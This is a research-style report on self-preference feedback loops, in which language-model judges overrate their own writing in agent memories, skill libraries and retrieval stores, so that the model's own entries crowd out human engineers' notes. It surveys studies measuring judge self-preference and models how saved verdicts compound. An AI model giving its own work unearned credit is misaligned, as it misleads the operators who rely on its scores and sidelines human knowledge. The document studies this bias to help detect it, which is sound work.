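# Self-preference feedback loops in model-ranked memory and retrieval

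## How a model's verdicts become part of what it remembers

A self-preference feedback loop can arise when a language model scores a collection of texts that includes its own writing, and those scores later affect which texts it reads or learns from. If the model overrates its own writing, that writing may make up a growing share of what it uses. This could happen in AI agents' memories, search indexes and training sets. Researchers have studied most parts of the loop separately, but few have run the whole loop.

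Consider a language model that works as a support agent at a cloud-hosting company, using tools to answer customers' questions about failing servers. It cannot read years of old tickets before every reply, so it works from notes, some of which it wrote after closing tickets and others of which human engineers wrote. For each question, the software gives the model a handful of notes. The model also scores every note for usefulness, and the software uses the scores to choose which notes to show next time. Suppose an engineer's note and one of the model's describe the same fix for the same timeout equally well. If the model gives its own note an 8 and the engineer's a 7, that difference stays in the database after the ticket closes.

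Systems close to this one are already in use. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an agent that has assisted human support staff on ByteDance's cloud platform since March 2025. By mid-January 2026 Vigil had collected 272,325 knowledge entries. Its store contains both solutions extracted from human analysts' replies and its own answers that a customer or analyst accepted with a click. Where nobody clicked, a model reviews the answer and keeps, updates or deletes the notes behind it. The model keeps the notes if the analyst goes on to say something consistent with them. It also treats silence as success, keeping the notes if the conversation moves on without returning to the topic. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar loop for Alibaba Cloud's support service. One model compares the agent's replies with those of human experts,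 and another process rewrites the agent's instructions where the replies fall short, including instructions that human experts wrote. Neither study was designed to measure whether the model favoured its own writing.

### Judges, stores and retrieval

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks pieces of text, or marks them pass or fail. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, where the judge gives one response an absolute score, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two.

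A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations. Agents make up for this with external memory, which Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, define as a repository outside the model that connects its fixed knowledge to a changing environment. At each step, the system retrieves the entries that fit the situation, and the model acts on its instructions, the new observation and the retrieved text. Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close to one another. The software converts the question into an embedding and fetches the entries nearest to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, contrast external memory with internal memory, which sits in the model's weights and working states. They collected 218 papers on agent memory from 2023 through 2025,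 with the steepest growth in the last year.

The loop can occur in collections other than an agent's memory. This report uses "store" for any collection that outlasts one task and that a model draws on later, such as a memory, a library of skills (written instructions for a kind of task), a search index, or a training set. Each item in a store is an "entry", and an "own entry" is one that the judging model wrote. "Exposure" is how often the system retrieves or shows an entry. More exposure gives an entry more chances to be used and judged again.

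### Where a verdict persists

A model's judgments are often used once and not saved. The support agent might draft three replies, rate them, send the best and discard the rest. If it overrates a flawed draft, one customer gets a worse answer, but the next ticket is unaffected. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the many systems that use a judgment locally, to select or criticise something at hand, with persistent memory, where the same judgment determines which past episodes the agent will retrieve later. A saved verdict therefore affects questions that the judge had not seen when it gave the verdict. It can also remain in use after the judge is replaced, because a company that switches to a new model may well keep the old scores.

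A verdict can persist at four points, the first of which is admission to the store. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a judge labels each finished task a success or a failure without a reference answer. The agent extracts a strategy to repeat from a success and a pitfall to avoid from a failure. Both enter the memory, and the verdict determines whether the agent later reads a course of action as advice or as a warning. After a false pass, in which the judge labels a failed task a success, the memory presents a mistake as a sound strategy. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more explicit gate that combines rule-based features with a single usefulness rating from a language model.

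A verdict can also fix a stored entry's weight or rank. The best-known example is *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulated small town of language-model characters. The model rates each memory once, when it is recorded, from 1 (mundane) to 10 (extremely poignant); cleaning up the room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Each later retrieval scores a memory by adding three numbers, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: its saved importance, its relevance to the present situation, and its recency. Recency shrinks by half a percent for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved, regardless of the event's age. A memory last retrieved a week ago keeps 43% of its recency value before rescaling, and one retrieved an hour ago keeps 99.5%, so retrieving a memory makes it more likely to be retrieved again. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the model also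 writes "reflections", general conclusions about its experience, which join the same record and compete with the observations for retrieval. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme.

Some agents see the saved score next to each retrieved episode, so the score can matter even when it plays no part in retrieval. Asadolahi and colleagues proved that if such an agent retrieves by similarity alone but relies more on high-scoring episodes, an inflated score gives a wrong episode more influence.

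Verdicts also accumulate in retirement, the removal of entries because of their poor records. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 maintains a list of insights from past attempts at tasks. Each new insight starts with a count of two. The model adds one when it upvotes or edits the insight, subtracts one when it downvotes it, and removes it when the count reaches zero. The counts were meant to guard against bad lessons, which even a successful attempt can suggest, but the same model writes the insights and votes on them. The agent reads the whole list before each task, so the count affects whether an insight stays on the list but not how it is ranked.

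*SELM* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) uses similar votes to manage a library of skills, but also uses task results, which come from automatic checks or reference answers. Each skill has a confidence score, which rises or falls by one with each upvote or downvote from a model, and a utility score, which is a running average of how well tasks went when the agent was given that skill. Retrieval gives utility a weight of 0.6 and relevance to the task 0.4. A skill whose confidence drops to zero, or whose utility falls below 0.05, is retired to a "graveyard", and no new skill can take its name. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, the model cast nine downvotes and three skills were retired. A revised library replaces the old one only if it does better on a separate set of tasks. Without this requirement, accuracy on the spreadsheet benchmark fell from 56.5% to 42.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. But because low confidence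 alone is enough to retire a skill, downvotes can still remove one with a good task record.

Finally, a judge can select training data. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes feedback loops in which a judge assesses a model's reasoning during training and the model improves by using those assessments. The verdict then moves from external memory into internal memory, the model's weights. An engineer can easily delete a note from a database, but there is no comparable way to remove one training example's influence from the weights.

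### EARM: keeping every relevance score

Many retrieval systems that use a language model as a judge fetch candidate entries by similarity, ask the model how relevant each one is, show the best few and then discard the scores. Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, regard this as wasteful. Their system, EARM (Experience-Amortized Reranking for Memory), keeps the scores and uses them to predict new ones.

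EARM maintains a matrix with a row for each memory entry and a column for each query. When a query arrives, similarity search brings up 200 candidates. The judge, a small Qwen3.5 model, scores some of them between 0 and 1, and EARM writes the results into the new column. It estimates the blank cells with this formula:

estimated score of entry i for query t = μ + αᵢ + βₜ + pᵢ · zₜ

Here μ is the general level of all scores. αᵢ is the bias of entry i, which is high if the entry tends to score well whatever the question. βₜ is the matching bias for the query, since a broad question suits many entries. The last term multiplies two short lists of numbers (of length two or eight in the experiments) and captures how well a particular sort of entry suits a particular sort of question. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how someone would rate a film they have not seen. EARM fits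 all these values by minimising the squared error on the scores it already has, plus a penalty that pulls the biases and lists towards zero. It then ranks the candidates by the judge's direct score where there is one and by the estimate otherwise, and passes the top 10 or 20 to the model that writes the answer.

As the matrix fills, the judge scores fewer candidates. For the first ten queries about a conversation, it scores all 200. For the next three blocks of ten, it scores 80, 50 and 40, and from the forty-first query onwards only 35, or 17.5%. After the first block, the candidates to be scored are chosen at random, half from the most similar entries and half from the others.

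Feng and colleagues tested EARM on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and graded them against the reference answers. When the answering model saw ten entries, similarity search alone gave 82.21% correct answers, the better version of EARM 88.83%, and a judge that scored all 200 candidates every time 91.62%. With twenty entries, the figures were 87.08%, 90.06% and 92.40%. EARM made 78,736 calls to the judge, while full scoring took 307,982. In the final stage, with 17.5% of candidates scored and ten entries shown, EARM was still 5.53 points ahead of similarity search. When only directly scored entries could reach the answering model, accuracy in the ten-entry setting was 86.04%, so the estimates added 2.79 points. About five of the ten entries shown were there because of an estimate.

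This works because αᵢ and the other terms pick up real regularities in which entries are useful, but they would pick up favouritism just as readily. Suppose the judge in the support example adds 0.05 to the score of every note it wrote, and that one of its notes and an equally useful note by an engineer have each received five scores. The judge's note has scored 0.05 higher on every kind of question, and an entry-specific bias captures exactly that pattern. With the other terms held fixed, EARM's fitting rule sets αᵢ to the entry's average surplus times n/(n + 0.1), where n is the number of scores and 0.1 is the strength of the penalty. For five scores the factor is 0.98, so the bias for the judge's note is 0.049 higher than for the engineer's. When a customer then asks something new and the judge scores neither note, EARM still places the judge's note 0.049 higher and gives it the tenth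 slot if the two are competing for it.

This is a calculation from the published formula, not an observed result. The favour carries over at about its original size, and the formula does not make it grow. EARM's random sampling lets a candidate with poor past scores get new ones, but these come from the same judge, so averaging more of them reduces noise without reducing the 0.05 favour.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension that lets an entry from outside the 200 candidates return based on its estimated score, but they did not include it in their experiments. Only entries that have been scored before can benefit, so the extension favors older entries over new ones, whether an engineer or the model wrote them.

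The experiments did not test self-preference. The team built the whole memory for each conversation before the first question and left it fixed. All the entries came through one extraction pipeline, and no answer went back into the store. EARM is therefore good evidence that saved verdicts can usefully steer exposure, but it does not show a feedback loop. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that relevance scores can be noisy and miscalibrated, and that filling in the matrix can spread the judge's errors.

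### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a build-up rests on four premises:

1. The judge favours its own entries beyond their merit. This tendency is self-preference.
2. The system saves the judge's verdicts, and the saved verdicts steer exposure.
3. Exposure brings an entry further favourable verdicts, or leads the model to write more entries of its own.
4. No independent check corrects the favour as fast as it accumulates. An independent check is a signal whose errors do not follow the judge's, such as a test result or a fresh human label.

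If all four hold, own entries receive a growing fraction of the store's total weight or exposure, called the own share. Entrenchment is growth in the own share over repeated rounds beyond what quality explains. It also includes cases where that surplus persists after its cause is gone, as when the company installs an even-handed judge but keeps the old scores. Growth alone is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a model can write notes faster than engineers can, and its notes may be better.

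Evidence from customer service supports Premise 1. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges gave its largest advantage to service agents from its own model family, though estimates of how much of such a gap is unearned depend heavily on how it is measured. Premise 2 depends on how a system is designed, and the systems above satisfy it in different ways.

Premise 3 is not obvious, because frequent use can also expose a bad note. Vigil's designers rely on this, expecting that an entry that leads to a rejected answer in a later session will trigger a review that corrects or deletes it. Whether use corrects a note or entrenches it depends on who judges the next answer. If the customer does, by seeing whether the server starts, frequent use makes a poor note more likely to be caught. If the model that wrote the note does, each use is another chance for it to favour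 its own work. Use can also reinforce a note by influencing what the model writes next. A model that has just read its own note on timeouts may write a similar one, leaving two in the store.

Premise 4 depends on speed. Most of these systems have some outside signal, such as the click on "Accept" in Vigil, the experts' replies in SkillForge, or the held-out tasks in SELM. But a judge that runs on every ticket can still outpace engineers who review a few dozen notes a month. Whether it does depends on how quickly its self-preference compounds, and a constant bias does not always compound.

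### Errors that stay whoever wrote them

Entrenchment is easy to confuse with error retention, in which bad entries stay in a store because the judge approves them, regardless of who wrote them. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an example under the name "Self-Confirmation Trap". A task forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries it anyway, the payment fails, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It then stores advice to reorder the steps and try again. The agent will read this wrong advice again, but storing it did not put any other author's entries at a disadvantage.

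Asadolahi and colleagues measured something similar on a larger scale. They define the bias of a stored episode as its grade minus its true usefulness, and they use the term "Echo Gap" for cases where wrong episodes get inflated grades and the most inflated ones also have the most influence on later decisions. The agent in their setting writes every episode itself, so its share of the memory is 100% from the start and cannot grow. Their finding is therefore about the retention of errors, however much self-preference contributes to the grades.

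Errors can persist even without a judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that answers questions from a store and writes its answers back, with no deletion or scoring. The agent retrieved false records and copied them, which added more false records to the store. Runs that began with 90% false records tended to end with the errors either largely diluted or filling almost the whole store. Only 3.6% of 220 runs finished in a middle band, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. Retrieval in these runs was uniformly random, so a preference for particular entries could not have caused this pattern.

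Entrenchment can also occur in a store with no errors. Suppose every note in the support agent's memory is correct. The judge still ranks its own notes higher, and the engineers' notes gradually stop being retrieved. Customers keep getting correct answers until one asks about an old storage controller that only an engineer wrote about.

A remedy for error retention may not reduce entrenchment, and vice versa. A judge that catches more mistakes will retain fewer errors but may still prefer its own prose among the correct notes, and a judge that treats all authors alike may still accept mistakes from all of them. The two faults also require different experiments. Error retention can be detected in any store where someone knows which entries are wrong. Detecting entrenchment requires a store with at least two authors, a record of who wrote what, and a measure of quality that does not come from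 the judge.

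## How far judges favour their own writing

Premise 1 is that a judge favours its own entries more than they merit. Researchers have tested this mainly on benchmark questions, where a judge compares two or more answers and nobody stores the result. These experiments cover only the first step of the feedback loop, so they can show whether a judge favours its own answers and by how much, but not whether that bias accumulates.

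### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, investigated whether judges favour their own writing because they recognise it. They defined self-preference as a judge scoring its own output above other authors' when human annotators consider the two equally good, and tested for it using summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. The team then fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to change how well they recognised their own text. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, in a roughly linear relationship.

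Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead, and measured it by perplexity. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Perplexity summarises how badly it predicted the tokens that a text actually contains:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gave every token one quarter. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability. Of the eight models in the study, GPT-4 in particular showed high self-preference. The judges also rated low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written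 it.

If a judge favours text because it recognises its own writing, only its own entries in the store benefit, but if it favours text because the style is familiar, entries by an engineer who happens to write like the model benefit too.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

A judge that picks its own answer nine times out of ten may simply write better answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out definitions that keep quality and bias apart. On each question, the judge compares its own answer with a reference answer by another model. Let s be the probability that it votes for its own, and let Y be 1 if its own answer really is better and 0 if it is worse. Then:

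raw self-preference: SP = average of s

deserved win rate: Acc = average of Y

bias = SP − Acc

The bias has two parts. Write s₀ for the average of s on questions where the judge's answer is worse, and s₁ for the average where it is better:

bias = (1 − Acc) · s₀ − Acc · (1 − s₁)

The first term measures how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and the second measures how often it doesn't vote for its own answer when that answer is better.

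Suppose the support agent's notes are better than the engineers' on 60 of 100 questions. The agent votes for its own note with an average probability of 0.85 on those 60 and 0.50 on the other 40. Its raw self-preference is 0.71 and its deserved win rate is 0.60, so its bias is 0.11. That bias equals the unearned credit on the 40 questions (0.20) minus the unrecognised merit on the 60 (0.09).

Even the 0.20 need not have anything to do with authorship. The questions on which a model writes a bad note tend to be ones it finds hard, and its vote there may be close to a coin toss, which would give 0.50 to anybody's bad note. To isolate authorship, one has to replace the model's bad note with an equally bad note by another author and ask for a second vote:

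excess self-preference = average of [ s(own note) − s(other author's note) ]

If the vote for the other author's note averages 0.45, the excess is 0.05 on these 40 questions, or 0.02 averaged over all 100. The remaining 0.18 of unearned credit is leniency any author would have received.

### Finding out which answer is better

Questions with checkable answers provide the firmest ground truth. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics (the MATH500 benchmark), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs that had to pass tests (MBPP+). Each of eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. Because many judges favour whichever answer comes first, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the study counted opposite verdicts as a tie.

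Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three benchmarks. Most of those choices were correct. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when only the opponent was right, stronger models chose their own wrong answer more often than weaker models did. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

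Most notes in an agent's memory have no answer key, so a judge's self-preference has to be measured against some other standard. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold judgments" from a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's, while Llama gave them 50.0% and the panel gave them 54.5%. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated itself, although a comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have suggested mild self-preference. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on 74 of the 100 pairs that both judged.

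By this measure, larger models were less biased. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points in contests against Llama 3.1 70B, and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. This is compatible with the finding that strong models favour their own wrong answers more, because the two teams measured different quantities. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured something close to s₀, the vote on questions the judge got wrong. The DBG score corresponds to the whole bias, in which s₀ is multiplied by the share of such questions. A strong model can have a high s₀ and a small bias because it gets few questions wrong.

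*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judges favour their own answers over others of about equal quality. The team had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 models to 100 everyday requests, then paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

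Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear effect. LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below a baseline of 42.2%.

Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so a gap of 0.25 does not guarantee equal quality. The baseline also counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it always equals half the rate at which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for preferences in style, and a judge that likes long answers but writes short ones would appear to disfavour itself.

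### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues made the strongest case that earlier studies had overstated self-preference. They reproduced four earlier sets of experiments and kept the questions on which the judge's answer had lost to the reference answer. For each question, they found answers by other models that had also lost to that reference. The judge then compared one of those answers with the reference, as it had compared its own. Any difference between the two votes is excess self-preference. The study covered 37,448 evaluation pairs.

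The gap was often close to zero or negative. The table shows seven of the 54 combinations of judge and task. The third column is the judge's vote for its own losing answer minus the published gap.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
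| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 31.0% | 27.9% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

The first row shows why the smallest Qwen model's DBG score is so large. Its votes were effectively random, and because its answers were rarely better than those of a 70-billion-parameter model, random voting gave it far more wins than the quality of its answers justified. It would have favoured any other model's weaker answers just as much.

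The paper's abstract applies the 89.6% figure to the results that survive the test, but the body gives it as the average share of measured self-preference that the test explains away. The published results support the body. Across the 50 combinations outside news summarisation, the measured effect shrank by an average of 89.6%; including the four summarisation results would raise the average to 93.5%. The average weights every combination equally and counts negative gaps as reductions of more than 100%, so it does not mean that nine tenths of every judge's self-preference was spurious. The abstract also reports that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant; in the published results, 28 of 54 do.

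Those 28 gaps range from 1 to 23 points, with a median of about 9. They include all six results for translation, all six for truthfulness, seven of eleven on MMLU and seven of eleven on programming, but only two of eleven on MATH500. Larger models are well represented among them, so the pattern that Chen, Wei and colleagues found remains. But the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is based on only 20 examples.

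None of the four results on news summaries held up, although Panickssery and colleagues had built their case on that task. The negative gaps on this task may, however, understate self-preference. For GPT-4, the substitute summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Both GPT-4's summaries and the substitutes lost to the reference, but the substitutes may have lost more narrowly, and GPT-4 could have voted for them more often because they were better.

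A judge might also favour its own wrong answer because it still rates the conclusion as correct. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B still preferred its own version by 13.5 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, averaged over the three benchmarks with answer keys. The gap was zero or negative for several smaller models. So at least some large judges respond to something in how the answer is written or argued.

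### Newer judges

The models in these experiments were mostly released in 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, on 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing the authors' names. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

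answer rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It remained when the team removed the scoring criteria, and it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, in simulated consultations with patients.

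The coin-toss problem could explain some of this self-preference. Random ranking pulls any answer's average rank towards 4.5, the middle of a list of eight, so it could lift the Qwen models' answers, which the other judges put near the bottom. It cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers. The published win rates imply that Sol ranked them at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

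The experiment has no independent measure of quality yet, because the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished. A model may favour the same treatment when it writes an answer and when it judges one, and it could be right about that treatment while the other seven judges are wrong. The result shows that verdicts depend on the judge, but not how many of the favoured answers should have ranked lower.

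Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no self-preference in a test with an objective standard. They asked models to accept or reject an edit that a program had confirmed would fix a fault in a draft, such as a missing keyword. Models rejected 15.3% of valid fixes to their own drafts when asked in the same conversation in which they had written them. Models from other families, seeing the same drafts for the first time, rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −12.9 to +2.7 points. The comparison is rough, since the other models' rejection rates varied from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they saw, and the sample was only 85 drafts by mid-tier models. Still, the result suggests that a model may accept a concrete correction to its own note even if it would rank that note too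 highly in a list.

### What the judge is told about the author

A store often labels each entry with its author, and the software may show the judge that label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of such a label from the effect of real authorship. To remove differences in prose, they had each of ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat this for a total of 30 selections. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

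All ten models then scored the unlabelled selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others, but some models made better selections by general agreement, and some judges were harsher. After the team adjusted for both and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, judges scored their own selections an average of 0.003 points higher. Individual judges still varied considerably, so some may still favour their own selections.

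In the second experiment, the team paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model". The "own" label led to scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label did. Real authorship made a difference of 0.02, which was not significant. Six of the ten judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

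The effect also appeared with full research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect with XSum summaries, where swapping the source labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places, when they revealed the authors' names. But they showed the judge product names, which it may not connect with itself, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge which work was its own. If that explains the difference, a database field reading "written by you" would be riskier than one containing a model's name, but neither team tested the two side by side.

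Labels cannot explain the favouritism that Ansari and colleagues found when answers were unlabelled. Familiarity is a better candidate, and the most direct evidence for it comes from Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. They collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four open-weight model families. Each family's answers received more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

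Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for text from other families. When the team controlled for this difference, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the effect, since something else could make a text both more predictable and rated higher.

Chae and colleagues regard their blind result as evidence against familiarity, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection drew on the same 200 sentences, so none contained the judge's own wording. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for familiar choices of content than against a preference for familiar prose. Chen, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that prose matters. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both competing answers in the same style, Llama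 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Recognition, familiarity and labels may all contribute to self-preference, in proportions that differ between judges.

### Whose text counts as the judge's own

Real stores contain entries that strain the definition of an own entry.

The judges studied by Awuni and colleagues favoured answers from their own model families, even though they never saw their own output. The own share does not include text by sibling models, the other members of the judge's family. If a company uses a large model as the judge and a smaller sibling to write notes, the own share could therefore be zero while the judge favours most of the store. The company would need to track the family's share as well. Family bias is hard to measure because a judge may also support its family's answers for being better. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for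 its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared heavily biased and Yi, the family with the weakest answers, appeared neutral. When they compared different judges on the same family's answers, both families received the same advantage of 7.6 points.

When the company installs a new version of its model, every old note becomes another model's work by the strict definition, although the prose may well be familiar to the new version. There is little direct evidence on how a new version would rate its predecessor's text against an unrelated model's. Panickssery and colleagues report a slight preference for summaries that a model wrote before fine-tuning over those it wrote afterwards, but they made that comparison to check whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries, and it does not answer this question. Recording the exact model version with each note would at least let someone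 test it.

The model also polishes notes written by people. For example, an engineer might discover that a timeout comes from a full disk, and the model might rewrite the explanation. If familiarity matters, the judge should favour the polished note over an equally useful one in the engineer's own words. Counting the polished note as a human entry would hide that preference, but if it is counted as the model's own, the record no longer shows that the knowledge came from the engineer. Polishing can also make a note clearer, so a fair test would check whether any change in the judge's score is matched by a change in how many tickets the note helps solve.

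The last case is the judge's own text under someone else's name. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the advantage went with the label: judges gave their own selections an average of 4.50 when the label credited another model, and other models' selections 4.91 when the label credited the judge. An import error that marked a batch of engineers' notes as the model's could therefore raise the notes' scores, and the own share, calculated from true authorship, would then fall. Self-preference in the sense of Premise 1 requires any labels the judge sees to be mostly right.

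### Which part of the bias can feed a loop

In a feedback loop, the split between leniency and excess self-preference matters more than the size of the raw bias. Suppose the support agent and the engineers each submit 100 notes, of which 30 are wrong. If the judge admits every correct note and half of the wrong ones, whoever wrote them, the store receives 85 notes from each side, including 30 wrong notes in total. If the judge instead admits 60% of its own wrong notes (the agent's) and still 50% of the engineers', the store receives 88 notes from the agent and 85 from the engineers. The agent's share rises from 50% to 50.9%, and the number of wrong notes rises to 33. Leniency accounts for 30 of those errors, and excess self-preference accounts for the other three and the whole rise in the agent's share.

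Leniency is harder to distinguish from favouritism when one side makes more mistakes. If the model and the engineers each write 100 notes, and 40 of the model's and 20 of the engineers' are wrong, a perfect judge would leave the model with an own share of 43%. An even-handed judge that admits half of all wrong notes would raise that share to 47%, but only because the model made more errors. Anyone looking for entrenchment has to allow for the difference in error rates before attributing a high own share to favouritism.

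It also matters whether the system saves scores or rankings. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers because it gave those low scores too. In a store with a single judge, low scoring affects all entries and largely cancels out. If the company later adds scores from a more lenient judge without putting them on the same scale, every note Terra had scored, including its own, would be at a disadvantage.

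Most notes in a working store are probably correct, but the test by Roytburg and colleagues covers only losing answers, so it gives no estimate for correct notes. The closest evidence is the comparison of near-equal answers by Yang and colleagues, where whether a judge favoured its own answers depended on the model. If those rates carried over to support notes, LongCat-Flash-Chat would favour its own notes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would favour the engineers' notes.

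## When a constant bias grows and when it does not

A judge that favours its own notes by the same margin in every round can leave their share almost unchanged, raise it slowly, or drive it close to 100%. The outcome depends on what the software does with the verdicts, so it can't be predicted from the size of the bias alone.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the support agent wrote half the notes in its store, engineers wrote the other half, and all the notes are equally good. In each round, the judge passes each of the agent's notes with a probability of 55% and each of the engineers' notes with a probability of 50%. These figures are illustrative, but some measured gaps are similar in size. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge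 favoured a smaller Llama model by 2.6 points.

### Case A: the store averages the scores

In the simplest design, the judge rescores every note in every round, whether or not anyone has used it, and the software saves each note's average score. After n rounds, an own note has about 0.55n passes and an engineer's note has about 0.50n. Their averages are therefore about 0.55 and 0.50 for any n, and the gap stays at five percentage points. If the software shows notes in proportion to their averages, own notes get 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.50) = 52.4% of the exposure in every round.

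The model's own notes get a much larger share of exposure if small differences in score lead to large differences in exposure. Asadolahi and colleagues analyse softmax retrieval, which gives each entry exposure in proportion to e^(score/T). The lower the temperature T, the more the highest scores dominate. With a five-point gap (0.05 in the formula), the model's own notes get 52% of the exposure at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 0.05 and 99% at T = 0.01. A strict top-ten list is the extreme case. If ten of the model's own notes fit the question, they fill all ten places.

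The exclusion can happen in the first round if the judge reports a precise score, such as 0.55 or 0.50. If the judge only votes pass or fail, noise delays the exclusion. After 100 rounds of voting, the model's own note has a higher average than an equally good note by an engineer about 76% of the time, and after 1,000 rounds, about 99%.

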